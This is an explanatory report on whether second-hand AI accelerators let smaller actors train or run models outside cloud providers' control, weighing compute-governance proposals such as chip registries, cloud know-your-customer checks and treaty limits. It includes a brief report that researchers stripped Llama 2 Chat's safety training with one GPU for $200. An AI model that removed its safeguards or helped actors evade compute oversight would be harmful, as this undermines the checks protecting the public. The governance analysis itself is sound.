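# Used and older AI accelerators as a route to owned computing power for smaller actors

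## Owned compute, cloud cutoffs and accelerator generations

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, most often a data-center graphics processing unit (GPU). Used accelerators are those that a data center bought, ran for some years and then sold. The secondary market covers sales of accelerators by anyone other than the maker and its authorized sellers, usually after first use. A buyer who runs used accelerators has owned compute, meaning computing power that the buyer owns instead of renting from a cloud company.

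*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described a market in which a few companies, such as Meta, Google and Amazon, are big enough to own their compute, while most other AI developers rent it from cloud providers. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud business. Renting saves a developer the trouble of running machines but exposes it to the provider's prices, priorities and policies. Used accelerators might let smaller actors avoid that exposure, where a smaller actor is any firm, university or group without a leading AI lab's budget and chip supply.

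### Why training takes many chips

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the model some data, measures how far off its predictions are, calculates how to change each parameter, and repeats this with the next batch. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s), and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

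A single chip is too slow to train a large model and usually has too little memory to hold one. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and the largest memory on a widely used older chip is 80 gigabytes. Training needs several times as much memory as the model itself, because the program also keeps running records of how each parameter has been changing. Developers therefore split the work across chips. They can give each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and a different share of the data, but the copies must then combine their corrections after each step. They can also cut the model into pieces and pass intermediate results from chip to chip, and large runs use both methods.

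Accelerators that work together spend part of their time exchanging data, and a chip does nothing useful while it waits, so the interconnect, the set of links that carry data between accelerators, matters nearly as much as the chips. Links between servers are much slower than links inside a server. For the eight-chip board of the B200, a 2024 accelerator, NVIDIA lists a total of 14.4 terabytes per second for the internal links and 0.8 terabytes per second for the network connections leading out, an eighteenfold drop. Operators usually keep a cluster, a group of accelerators that works as a single system, in one place to limit the time spent on communication.

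Developers also use accelerators for fine-tuning and inference. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialized set of data, typically with far less compute than the original training. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but according to Sastry and colleagues in 2024, popular models produced so many answers that inference took up most of the world's AI compute.

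Used chips that work well for inference can still make a poor training cluster. Requests to a trained model are independent of each other, so ten small groups of chips can serve ten sets of users without communicating, whereas a training run needs all the chips in the cluster to stay synchronized.

### What a cloud cutoff takes away

A cloud cutoff occurs when a cloud provider refuses, suspends or ends computing service to a customer. The provider owns the machines and controls the software that lets customers log in, so it can do this without visiting the customer or getting a court order.

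A customer cut off by its cloud provider can lose access to its data as well as its processing power. In May 2026 an automated action at Google Cloud cut off Railway, which hosts other developers' software and spends about $2 million a month with Google. According to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again*, Railway lost its servers and database without warning, its customers' software went down too, and service came back after eight hours. An AI developer cut off during a training run would lose the accelerators and, unless it kept copies elsewhere, its data and the saved versions of the partly trained model.

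Cloud providers sometimes cut off customers because of how their services are being used. In December 2023 OctoML ended its business with Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, after press reports that users were making images that might count as child pornography (404 Media, *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*). In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after an internal review found preliminary evidence supporting press reports of a surveillance system in Gaza and the West Bank (Reuters, in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025).

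Civitai immediately began looking for another provider. A customer refused by one company loses access to the cloud only if the other providers also refuse or a government requires them to.

A cloud provider cannot cut off hardware that the customer owns and houses itself, because there is no account to close. Sastry and colleagues emphasize that chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical, so someone can deny a user access to them. But that happens when a seller refuses a sale or a provider revokes access to rented machines. After a sale, anyone who wants to stop the owner has to seize the chips, cut off something the chips need to run, or win in court. Chips that an authority could disable remotely would change this, and Sastry and colleagues include remote enforcement through hardware among the mechanisms policymakers might explore.

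Chip owners aren't self-sufficient, because they still need electricity, a building and a network connection. If they keep their servers in a rented hall, the landlord can end the arrangement, just as a cloud provider can.

### Short of chips, or turned away

Smaller actors come to the secondary market for two quite different reasons, and the case for used hardware changes with the reason.

Some smaller actors lack the money for compute or can't find enough supply. The Information reported in April 2026 that AI startups, including well-funded ones, were struggling to get GPUs because Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting them to their own teams and to bigger customers, leaving smaller firms to compete for the rest at higher prices. Buying new hardware is also expensive. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a 128-GPU cluster entirely from second-hand parts and ran it for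 a year, put the price of a single server with eight B200s at about $600,000. Universities have had a milder version of the problem for longer, since their compute has grown far more slowly than industry's.

For a buyer like this, buying used accelerators makes sense only if the total cost is lower than renting. That total includes the purchase price and a performance penalty, which is the extra chips, electricity, time and engineering that older chips need to do the same work. If the penalty is larger than the saving on the hardware, the buyer is better off renting from the cloud, even with a wait for capacity.

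Other actors may have plenty of money, but providers have refused to serve them, or they expect to be refused. For them, a slow and power-hungry cluster can still be worth having, because the alternative is no cluster at all. Whether they can find someone who will sell to them depends largely on know-your-customer checks, which require a seller or cloud provider to establish who a customer is and what the purchase is for. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, had a provision of this kind for foreign customers renting very large amounts of cloud compute.

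So a finding that old chips waste electricity is a strong argument against them for a startup on a budget. It matters much less to a group that no cloud provider will serve, unless the waste is so large that the group can't power the machines or finish a run in a useful time.

### Four generations of accelerator

A generation is a family of accelerators released together. The four generations below all come from NVIDIA, which designed over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

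| Accelerator | Release year | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Interconnect within a server (GB/s per chip) | Rated power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16 or 32 | 300 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 600 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 900 | up to 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 180 | 1,800 | up to 1,000 |

The V100 row comes from a datasheet by NVIDIA (2019) and the A100 row from one by NVIDIA (2021), which also has a chart dating the V100 to 2017 and the A100 to 2020. In their work on prices, Cao and colleagues count the V100's age from May 2018 instead. The H100's specifications come from an NVIDIA product page. NVIDIA publishes the B200's speed for a board of eight, so the table gives one eighth of that figure.

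Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so a comparison between chips means little unless both figures use the same format, such as 16 bits, which all four chips handle at full speed. The speeds in the table also leave out sparsity, a feature that lets the A100 and its successors skip some of the arithmetic when a developer has set part of a model's parameters to zero. Sparsity doubles the speed on paper, but ordinary training can't rely on it. NVIDIA's H100 page nevertheless shows only the doubled figure of 1,979 in its 16-bit row, with an asterisk. Comparing that figure with the A100's 312 makes the H100's advantage look twice as large as it is.

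All four rows describe the SXM version of the chip, a module that plugs into a special server board with fast links between chips. NVIDIA also sold the V100 and A100 as PCIe cards, which fit an ordinary server slot. The V100 card is only a little slower at arithmetic (112 trillion FLOP/s), but its interconnect runs at 32 gigabytes per second, compared with 300 for the module. If a listing says only "V100", a buyer who plans to train on many chips at once still needs to find out which version it is.

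### Counting compute

An H100-equivalent is the amount of any hardware that matches the peak speed of one H100. By the 16-bit figures above, one B200 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and one H100-equivalent takes a little over three A100s or about eight V100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many accelerators the big designers have shipped, uses the same unit but compares chips at 8 bits, which gives the same ratios for the A100 and B200. NVIDIA's datasheet has no 8-bit speed for the V100, so 16 bits is the better basis for comparing older chips. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and interconnect, so eight V100s have about the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100 but will often do less work in practice.

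The amount of training a cluster can do follows from a short formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from their own memory and from each other, and because a run stops when something breaks. The other terms are easy to look up or decide, but utilization depends on the quality of the cluster and the skill of the people running it, so it accounts for most of the uncertainty in any estimate.

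Take a single A100 running for one day at 40% utilization. Its peak speed is 312 trillion, or 3.12 × 10^14, operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

1 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP

The 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is a little over nine million A100-days at this rate.

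### Why operators retire working chips

Data center operators sell working accelerators, even while startups are queuing for them, mainly because electricity is limited. A data center has a fixed supply of power, and getting more can take years, so an operator who is already using all of it can only add new chips by removing old ones.

The trade is a good one for the operator. Suppose a site can spare one megawatt for the rated power of its chips. (Epoch AI estimates that the whole site would draw about twice that, including servers, networking and cooling.) One megawatt runs either 2,500 A100s, with a combined peak of 780,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 1,000 B200s, with a combined peak of 2,250,000 trillion, nearly three times as much. Epoch AI likewise puts the B200 at roughly three times the A100's computation per watt. It gives the general trend as an improvement of about 40% a year, which looks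 a bit high, because its own doubling time of 2.7 years works out at nearer 30%, as does the step from A100 to B200.

How soon operators remove chips from their data centers is less certain. Cao and colleagues say that operators phase out many data-center GPUs after about three years, in line with their warranties. Epoch AI describes the working life of AI hardware as controversial and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. It also found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, but a chip no longer used for frontier training can still earn money running inference in the same data center. An operator with spare power has good reason to keep it there, especially during the GPU shortages that lead smaller actors to look for used accelerators.

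## Four views on whether used accelerators matter

Few authors have asked whether used accelerators let smaller actors train AI, or whether they make cutting off those actors' cloud access less effective. The four views below come from related debates about how fast chips lose value, who gets access to AI, and compute governance (regulating AI by controlling the chips it runs on). Some of the people cited probably did not intend to take a position on used accelerators.

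The views also overlap. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, co-wrote a leading source for three of the four. A person can consistently think that used chips help outsiders, that they weaken controls on clouds, and that better algorithms matter more than either effect. The views differ mostly on how large each effect is.

### Used chips open AI to outsiders

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *DumpsterCluster* for using retired chips on grounds of cost and security of supply. A retired chip sells for a small fraction of the price of a new one.

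The supply argument is that few companies make advanced chips, so a war, a natural disaster or a surge in demand can delay everyone's orders at once. In recent shortages, according to Cao and colleagues, some buyers waited more than six to twelve months for new hardware and others got none, partly because sellers served the biggest cloud companies first. Used chips have already been made, and buyers can get them right away from many sellers in many places. Export controls on the newest technology also affect them less. For an organization in a country with little access to new GPUs, the second-hand market may be the only practical way to get started.

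The chip industry has a related argument, the "value cascade". SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes a version in which a GPU trains large models for its first two years, does real-time inference (answering users while they wait) in years three and four, and runs batch work, such as processing a pile of documents overnight, in years five and six. Only training needs the newest chips, and demand for everything else is large enough to absorb the chips no longer used for training.

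Ordinary servers provide a precedent. In 2020 Amazon began writing off the cost of its servers over four years instead of three, because it kept finding paying work for old machines, and the three biggest cloud companies now all use six. SiliconANGLE expects the period for AI hardware to settle at about five years. It discloses that many of the companies it discusses are sponsors or clients, and longer write-off periods make those companies' profits look better.

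In a note reported in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), analysts at the investment research firm Alpine Macro estimated that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. They also said that Google was still running its own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full utilization. In their view, customers can often make up for older chips in inference by using more of them.

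Google still uses its old chips, though. Much of the cascade can happen inside one company, where a chip moves from the training cluster to the chatbot service and is never sold. The better this works for the owners, the fewer chips reach outsiders and the more they cost. So evidence that old chips stay in use supports the claim that they are useful, but it counts against the claim that smaller actors can get them cheaply. Cao and colleagues point to a similar problem with their own proposal: used chips are cheap because few people want them, and prices would probably rise if many organizations started building clusters from them.

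Cao and colleagues make a good case that old chips give outsiders access to running models that somebody else trained, but a much weaker case that outsiders can train their own. Their cluster ran existing models and trained none, and they say the approach suits inference much better than training. One reason they give is the slow links between old chips. Another is breakdowns, because a single failure in a run lasting weeks can force the operator to go back to a saved copy and repeat the work. Their savings also depend on cheap electricity.

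If the optimists are right, more startups, universities and firms in poorly supplied countries should be doing paid work on chips two or three generations old, and their prices should stop falling as demand catches up.

### Controls on clouds alone leave a gap

Easy access for outsiders looks less attractive to a government that wants to keep AI chips from certain customers. Sastry and colleagues observe that anyone who wants to use such chips must either possess or rent them. Rules that apply only to cloud providers cover only renters, and they give customers who are turned away a reason to buy chips instead.

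Sastry and colleagues think governments can regulate compute because it has four properties that data and algorithms mostly lack:

- Detectability: large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and look up their speed.
- Concentrated supply: very few companies design and make the advanced ones.

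Resale affects these properties differently. An old chip, once found, is as easy to count as a new one. A cluster of old chips may even be easier to detect, because it uses more power for the same work. Eight V100s, rated at 2,400 watts in total, roughly match the peak speed of one 700-watt H100. But concentrated supply helps a government only when chips are first sold. NVIDIA knows who its large customers are, whereas a few thousand retired GPUs sold through brokers could end up with hundreds of owners whom neither NVIDIA nor any government can identify.

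People who take this seriously want to track the chips themselves, for instance through a registry to which makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. Sastry and colleagues discuss a registry as an option without endorsing it, and they would exempt small-scale hardware from controls. They expect people to look for ways around any restriction. They note that US limits on chip exports to China give actors who can't get high-end chips an incentive to use more lower-grade ones. A firm that every cloud provider has refused has the same incentive.

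Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think that AI far more capable than people at every mental task could cause human extinction. They propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building such AI for as long as necessary. Under the treaty, governments would locate existing chips as well as track new ones.

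Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so today's stock would still matter even if rapid growth in chip production soon made it a tiny share of the world's compute. A hidden cluster of 50,000 A100s can train the same model whether the rest of the world has a million accelerators or a hundred million.

They also reject voluntary registration, because some owners would refuse and rival governments would suspect each other of hiding chips. Remote monitoring has the same problem, since an owner nobody can find can decline to install the software. Their treaty would ban holdings of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Measured by 16-bit speed, that limit is about 50 A100s or 126 V100s. Cao and colleagues assembled 128 V100s from second-hand parts, which would put them just over it.

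The point about absolute numbers seems right to me as arithmetic, but it needs two further assumptions.

Someone has to gather enough of the scattered chips in one place, because 50,000 GPUs spread over a thousand laboratories can't easily train one large model. The models that such a cluster can train also have to be dangerous in themselves, even if the leading labs have much better ones. Someone who worries only about the most advanced models has little reason to look for old V100s.

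If this view is right, stricter checks at cloud companies will probably send refused customers to second-hand sellers, particularly to sellers who ask few questions, and the chips already in circulation will probably remain a concern for years.

### Used chips change little

Skeptics can draw on two separate arguments, one about the resale market and one about cloud providers.

The argument about resale comes from *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 piece on accounting by Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Cloud companies spread the cost of a chip over five or six years, and if it loses its value sooner, they overstate their profits until then. The investor Michael Burry, whose warning Ma also reported, estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. An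 NVIDIA spokesperson responded to such concerns by pointing to the secondary market, where buyers put older chips to new uses. Kshirsagar set out three conditions that this response would have to meet to succeed.

Used accelerators would need enough buyers to absorb the supply at meaningful prices. NVIDIA's data center business brings in more than $115 billion a year, and the market for older chips is a fraction of that. Most companies that use AI rent it from the big cloud providers and have no use for a server of their own.

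New chips would also have to arrive slowly enough for buyers to absorb the old ones. Kshirsagar draws a comparison with Tesla's price cuts on new cars. Used Teslas then lost 25 to 30% of their value a year, because few people will buy a used car if a new one costs the same. NVIDIA hasn't cut its prices, but releasing a better chip every 12 to 18 months lowers the value of older chips in much the same way.

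Finally, rental prices would have to be healthy, because most customers can rent a GPU instead of buying a used one. The H100's rental price had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.50. By December 17, 2025, it was $2.10, and the A100's was $1.35, according to the data firm Silicon Data. Kshirsagar concluded that customers were paying little more than the cost of operating the machines.

That conclusion looks too strong. An A100 is rated at 400 watts, or about 800 with its share of the site's other equipment. At the US industrial price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour that Cao and colleagues use, its electricity costs about 10 cents an hour, against a rental price of $1.35. Staff, buildings and networks would have to cost many times as much as the electricity to use up the difference. Customers were also paying about twice as much per unit of peak speed for the A100 as for the H100, which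 is hard to explain if hardly anyone wants the older chip.

The argument's other point about electricity is stronger. Operators short of power already have a reason to replace old chips, and Kshirsagar adds that once the electricity and cooling for an old chip cost more than its output is worth, its value approaches zero. But a chip can be worth replacing long before it becomes unprofitable to run. A cloud company may remove an A100 because a B200 would earn more in its place, even though the A100 still earns far more than it costs to run. A buyer with spare power can then use the A100.

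The size of the efficiency gap depends on the measure. Kshirsagar cites a Silicon Data index on which Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, is about 25 times as efficient. By peak 16-bit speed per watt, the B200 is about 1.6 times as good as the H100. The larger figure presumably reflects some other measure, and applying it to training without knowing which would be a mistake.

A buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling, networking and people who know how to operate them, and this is the point that applies best to smaller actors. Kshirsagar argues that the organizations that have all this are largely the same ones that are selling old chips or renting them out, so there is no reserve of empty data centers to take the used chips. That may well be true of the market as a whole, but a single determined buyer needs only enough data center space for its own cluster.

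Used chips could still matter to smaller actors even if the accounting argument is right. Kshirsagar accepts that old chips will find buyers, just not at prices that justify writing them off over five or six years. A glut that lowers resale prices would hurt cloud companies' accounts but make chips more affordable for a university with a small budget. There may no longer be a glut, however, since The Information reported a GPU shortage and rising rental prices in April 2026.

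One view is that clouds are a good place to watch for dangerous AI development, even if some hardware lies outside them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do to combat money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, record who uses how much compute, verify what customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules.

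Providers already have most of the information they need. They know how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, and they can measure power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from inference without reading the customer's code or data. Few companies can supply compute at the scale a frontier model requires, meaning a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing systems, so a government would deal with only a few providers.

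Heim and colleagues argue that it would be hard for a developer to escape notice by splitting a training run among several providers, because each new generation of frontier models needs roughly ten times the compute of the last. If the reporting threshold is just above the size of today's largest runs, a developer would have to divide a next-generation run among more than ten providers, each with a very large cluster to spare.

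The same reasoning applies to used chips. At 40% utilization, a training run at the 2023 US executive order's threshold would take about 100,000 A100s three months. If the main danger comes from runs of that size, a startup with a few hundred old GPUs is not a serious gap in the system.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is weaker when developers own their hardware, because no independent party can then check a developer's reports or cut off its access. They suggest whistleblower programs, closer regulation and perhaps direct inspections. They also count a company that uses its own chips as a compute provider, so that it can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. That might work for Meta, whose data centers are publicly known, but not for a cluster the government doesn't know about.

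The 2023 order required owners to report only clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that this threshold would miss some clusters able to train frontier models. An owner could have held about 320,000 A100s, measured at their 16-bit speed, without reaching the threshold.

If the skeptics are right, smaller actors will use second-hand chips mainly for inference and modest training runs, and the main cloud providers will still be able to stop almost anyone from training a frontier model by refusing them service.

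### Falling compute needs matter more than resale

All of this assumes that dangerous or valuable models will continue to need large clusters. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as the cost of training a model of a given quality falls. The paper doesn't discuss resale, but its model suggests that resale may matter little.

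In their model, a developer invests an amount of money *i*, which buys a compute budget of *b* operations, which in turn produces a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h is hardware price performance, or how many operations a dollar buys. The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance a developer gets from those operations. Both improve over time, so the same money produces a better model each year. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

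They distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps everyone, including the companies with the largest budgets.

Pilz and colleagues expect leading companies to keep discovering new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. Suppose an ability appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first, a medium-sized company reaches it after further improvements, and eventually an individual can too, but by then the biggest spender has reached a higher level.

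Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a leading lab has 100 times the compute of a small firm and both keep their compute constant, the firm reaches each new capability a little over four years after the lab. If used chips let the firm double its compute for the same money, the lag shrinks by seven or eight months. If they let it have ten times as much, the lag shrinks by about two years.

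By the same reasoning, moving from an A100 to an H100, which roughly triples peak speed, gains about as much as a year of better algorithms. A firm with A100s can match what H100 owners can do today mostly by waiting, although H100 owners will have improved by then too.

So resale isn't negligible in this model, and it differs from most other improvements. Better algorithms help both leaders and followers, while discounts on old chips mainly help buyers who have the space and power to run them. Resale therefore produces an access effect with little performance effect. Leading companies do benefit from selling their old chips, but they can't stay ahead by filling a power-limited data center with A100s.

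Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the simple version of the model leaves out a good deal. Leading companies widen the gap by raising their spending much faster than others and keeping some of their best algorithms secret. But once a model is good enough for a task, further improvement is worth little and slower developers can catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now brings almost no improvement.

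Smaller actors also don't have to train every model they use. Some large developers publish their models' parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. That work didn't require a used cluster, and losing cloud access would hardly have prevented it.

Still, a group that no cloud provider will serve might be able to start now with used accelerators instead of waiting until the work fits on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think that if the trend continued, consumer machines would eventually become dangerous and tracking data center chips would no longer be enough.

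A delay of a few years matters more for some risks than for others. A company four years behind its competitors may not survive, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon may be just as dangerous even if the leading labs have a better model. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading labs can use their stronger models for defense, for example to find and fix software flaws before weaker models exploit them, but they warn that in biology the attacker may have the advantage.

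If this view is right, the number of groups able to train a model of a given quality should grow quickly, and the leading companies should stay ahead, however many used chips are for sale.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

1. How many working accelerators leave large data centers, and what do they cost? Outsiders benefit most from a glut. If cloud companies keep their old chips busy for six years, there won't be much to buy.
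2. How large is the performance penalty? The answer matters most to buyers who could rent instead.
3. Can an organization without a data center business build a cluster from used parts and keep it running? Kshirsagar's point about power, cooling and skill matters most here.
4. How large a training run can such a cluster finish? Used chips could be excellent for inference and still pose little challenge to oversight of frontier training.
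5. Do second-hand sellers turn away the customers that cloud providers refuse? If they do, or if they charge such customers far more, buying is less of an escape from a cutoff.
6. Can governments find chips after they have changed hands? A registry that starts with new chips may do nothing about the ones already in circulation.
7. How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling? The faster it falls, the less a buyer gains from a large cluster of old chips, and the sooner a small one is enough.

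## How many used accelerators are for sale, and at what price

NVIDIA has sold several million A100s and H100s, and estimates of those sales are fairly good. The evidence about resale is much weaker. Nobody has published a count of how many of these chips have left the data centers that bought them, or how many are for sale now. The available evidence is mostly individual listings, one marketplace's description of its own customers, and rental prices, which indicate how much owners can earn by keeping their chips.

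### How many NVIDIA sold

Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's quarterly sales from the company's revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. The estimates for the A100 add up to about 900,000 from the start of 2022 to the end of 2023. (The low ends of the quarterly ranges add up to about 690,000 and the high ends to 1.16 million.) NVIDIA also sold about 120,000 A800s, a version with slower links that it made for China after US export controls blocked sales of the A100 there.

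This total is too low because NVIDIA released the A100 in 2020 and the series starts in 2022. An older Epoch AI dataset covers the missing years, though it estimates the combined speed of the chips in operation instead of counting them. Its estimate for Ampere, the A100's generation, is 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s in early 2022, the combined speed of about a million A100s. Adding the later sales brings the total to roughly two million.

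The older dataset alone gives a higher figure, with Ampere peaking at 8.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 2024, or nearly 2.9 million A100s. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing NVIDIA's data center revenue among chip models according to their shares of a list of known clusters, which it thinks covers only about 20% of the total. The estimate probably can't be narrowed further than two to three million.

H100 sales are easier to estimate because the newer data series covers the chip's whole time on the market. NVIDIA had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by late October 2025 (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), plus about 120,000 H800s for China.

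| Accelerators | Estimated number | Combined peak speed in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.9 million | 0.1 million |
| A100 and A800 | 2 to 3 million | 0.6 to 0.9 million |
| H100, H200 and H800 | 4.4 million | 4.4 million |

The V100 figure comes from the older dataset by the same conversion.

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold B200s and B300s equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2025. All the A100s ever made have less than half that computing power, so resold A100s can't make much difference to the world's total. But a smaller actor doesn't need much of the total. One percent of two million A100s is 20,000 chips, far more than most startups or universities could house.

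### How many have left service

Epoch AI's sales series does not subtract broken or retired chips. The older dataset does, but only by assuming an average chip life of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Epoch AI chose this as a compromise between two failure rates. The first came from a cluster of 18,688 older NVIDIA GPUs, where each chip failed about once every 2.9 years. The second came from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, where 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days equate to about one failure per chip every nine years.

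Neither rate says much about resale. Many failures are temporary, and many retired chips still work.

NVIDIA had sold about 930,000 H100s and H200s by the end of 2023, and it sold another 2.7 million in 2024. If operators followed the three-year cycle that Cao and colleagues describe, the first group would be leaving data centers now and the second would leave during 2027.

There is little sign of this so far. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, held in August 2026 because its fiscal years run almost a year ahead of the calendar, NVIDIA described its hardware as fully utilized in every cloud it serves. CoreWeave, a cloud company specializing in GPU rental, has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The contracts are stronger evidence than NVIDIA's statement, because CoreWeave's customers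 are committing their own money, while NVIDIA has an interest in persuading customers that its chips last.

Some chips also leave service without being offered to anyone. Linda Li of Re-Teck, a company that handles retired electronics, argues that operators need to plan a second use for AI hardware before installing it, and that those who don't can end up with valuable equipment sitting idle (Vincent (2026), in *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Re-Teck sells this planning, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Idle stock is one more reason the number of chips retired could differ a lot from the number for sale, and nobody has measured either.

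### How old chips reach buyers

Large operators mostly pass retired servers to disposal firms, which erase the data, test the parts and resell whatever is worth reselling. Brokers find buyers for lots they may not hold themselves. Exit Technologies' *Buy Used A100 80G For less* lists typical broker terms. The company quotes for A100s in multiples of eight, because each server holds eight, and sells them loose or inside the server. It generally wants payment in advance and ships about a week after the buyer finalizes the order. Procurri's *NVIDIA DGX A100 Servers available!* offers complete eight-chip servers of NVIDIA's own design, but buyers have to ask for the price.

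Public bodies sometimes sell used computers at auction. In 2024 the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a scientific supercomputer with about 8,000 ordinary processors and no accelerators, for $480,000. Faulty connectors in the cooling system had made it hard to maintain, and about 1% of its servers had failed.

In July 2026, Compute Exchange, which already helped customers reserve rented GPUs, launched a marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs, mainly A100s and H100s. Buyers submit a request, and the company matches them with suppliers it has vetted and helps with shipping and payment. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), startups, cloud providers and other businesses have submitted requests for anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs.

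Those numbers describe demand. A startup can ask for 20,000 H100s and get none, or send the same request to four brokers. Compute Exchange's chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, whose rental prices Mihir Kshirsagar used to argue that old chips were losing their value. She therefore has a stake in both a widely used price index and a busy resale market.

Cloud companies design many of their own accelerators and mostly keep them, so few reach these sellers. Epoch AI estimates that Google took delivery of about 1.1 million of its own chips between October 2022 and the end of 2023, more than all the A100s and A800s that NVIDIA sold in 2022 and 2023. Amazon may have added 3.5 million of its own in 2024 and 2025, though Epoch AI calls part of that estimate speculative. These chips depend on circuit boards and software built for one company's data centers, so an outsider would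 struggle to use them even if a broker had some.

Owners may also destroy accelerators for security reasons, but no figures exist on how many. An accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power is off, so a careful owner has more reason to shred the storage drives than the GPUs, but some contracts may require destroying everything.

The newest systems could be a bigger problem for future buyers. A100 and H100 servers hold eight chips each, and a dealer can sell one server or a hundred. NVIDIA now sells most of its best hardware as liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips. One such rack, the GB300 NVL72, can cost as much as $6.5 million, according to HardverFokusz's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026). Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was designed as one integrated system instead of a set of standard components (Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for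 cloud giants*). When owners retire these racks, dealers will have trouble splitting them into lots that a university can afford, and buyers will need a building with liquid cooling. The supply of eight-chip servers may therefore peak with the H100 generation.

### Two A100 clusters

Buyers can already find whole clusters for sale. The refurbisher Core 4 Solutions lists 240 A100s for $2,599,999, or about $10,800 a chip (*240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster*).

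The price covers servers, networking and cooling as well as the chips. Three racks hold ten servers each, and each server has eight 80GB A100s on a server board, two 64-core processors and 768GB of ordinary memory. Every A100 has its own 100-gigabit network adapter. A fourth rack holds the cooling equipment, 23 switches for the fast network that links the servers, several more for other traffic, and over 200 cables. Core 4 Solutions includes a one-year warranty and sends replacements before failed parts are returned.

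This is close to a complete training cluster, and would save a small team months of finding compatible parts. But the racks are liquid-cooled and in a format that most ordinary server rooms don't use, so the buyer needs a suitable building. At 400 watts each, the A100s alone would draw 96 kilowatts.

In October 2026 the same company advertised a cluster 40 times as large on eBay. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reported that the listing offered 9,600 A100s in 300 racks for $59.7 million, or about $6,200 a chip.

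ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) reports that each rack has four servers with eight A100s apiece, plus three servers without accelerators that manage the system. The A100s are the 40GB version, with half the memory of the chips in the smaller cluster, which partly explains the lower price.

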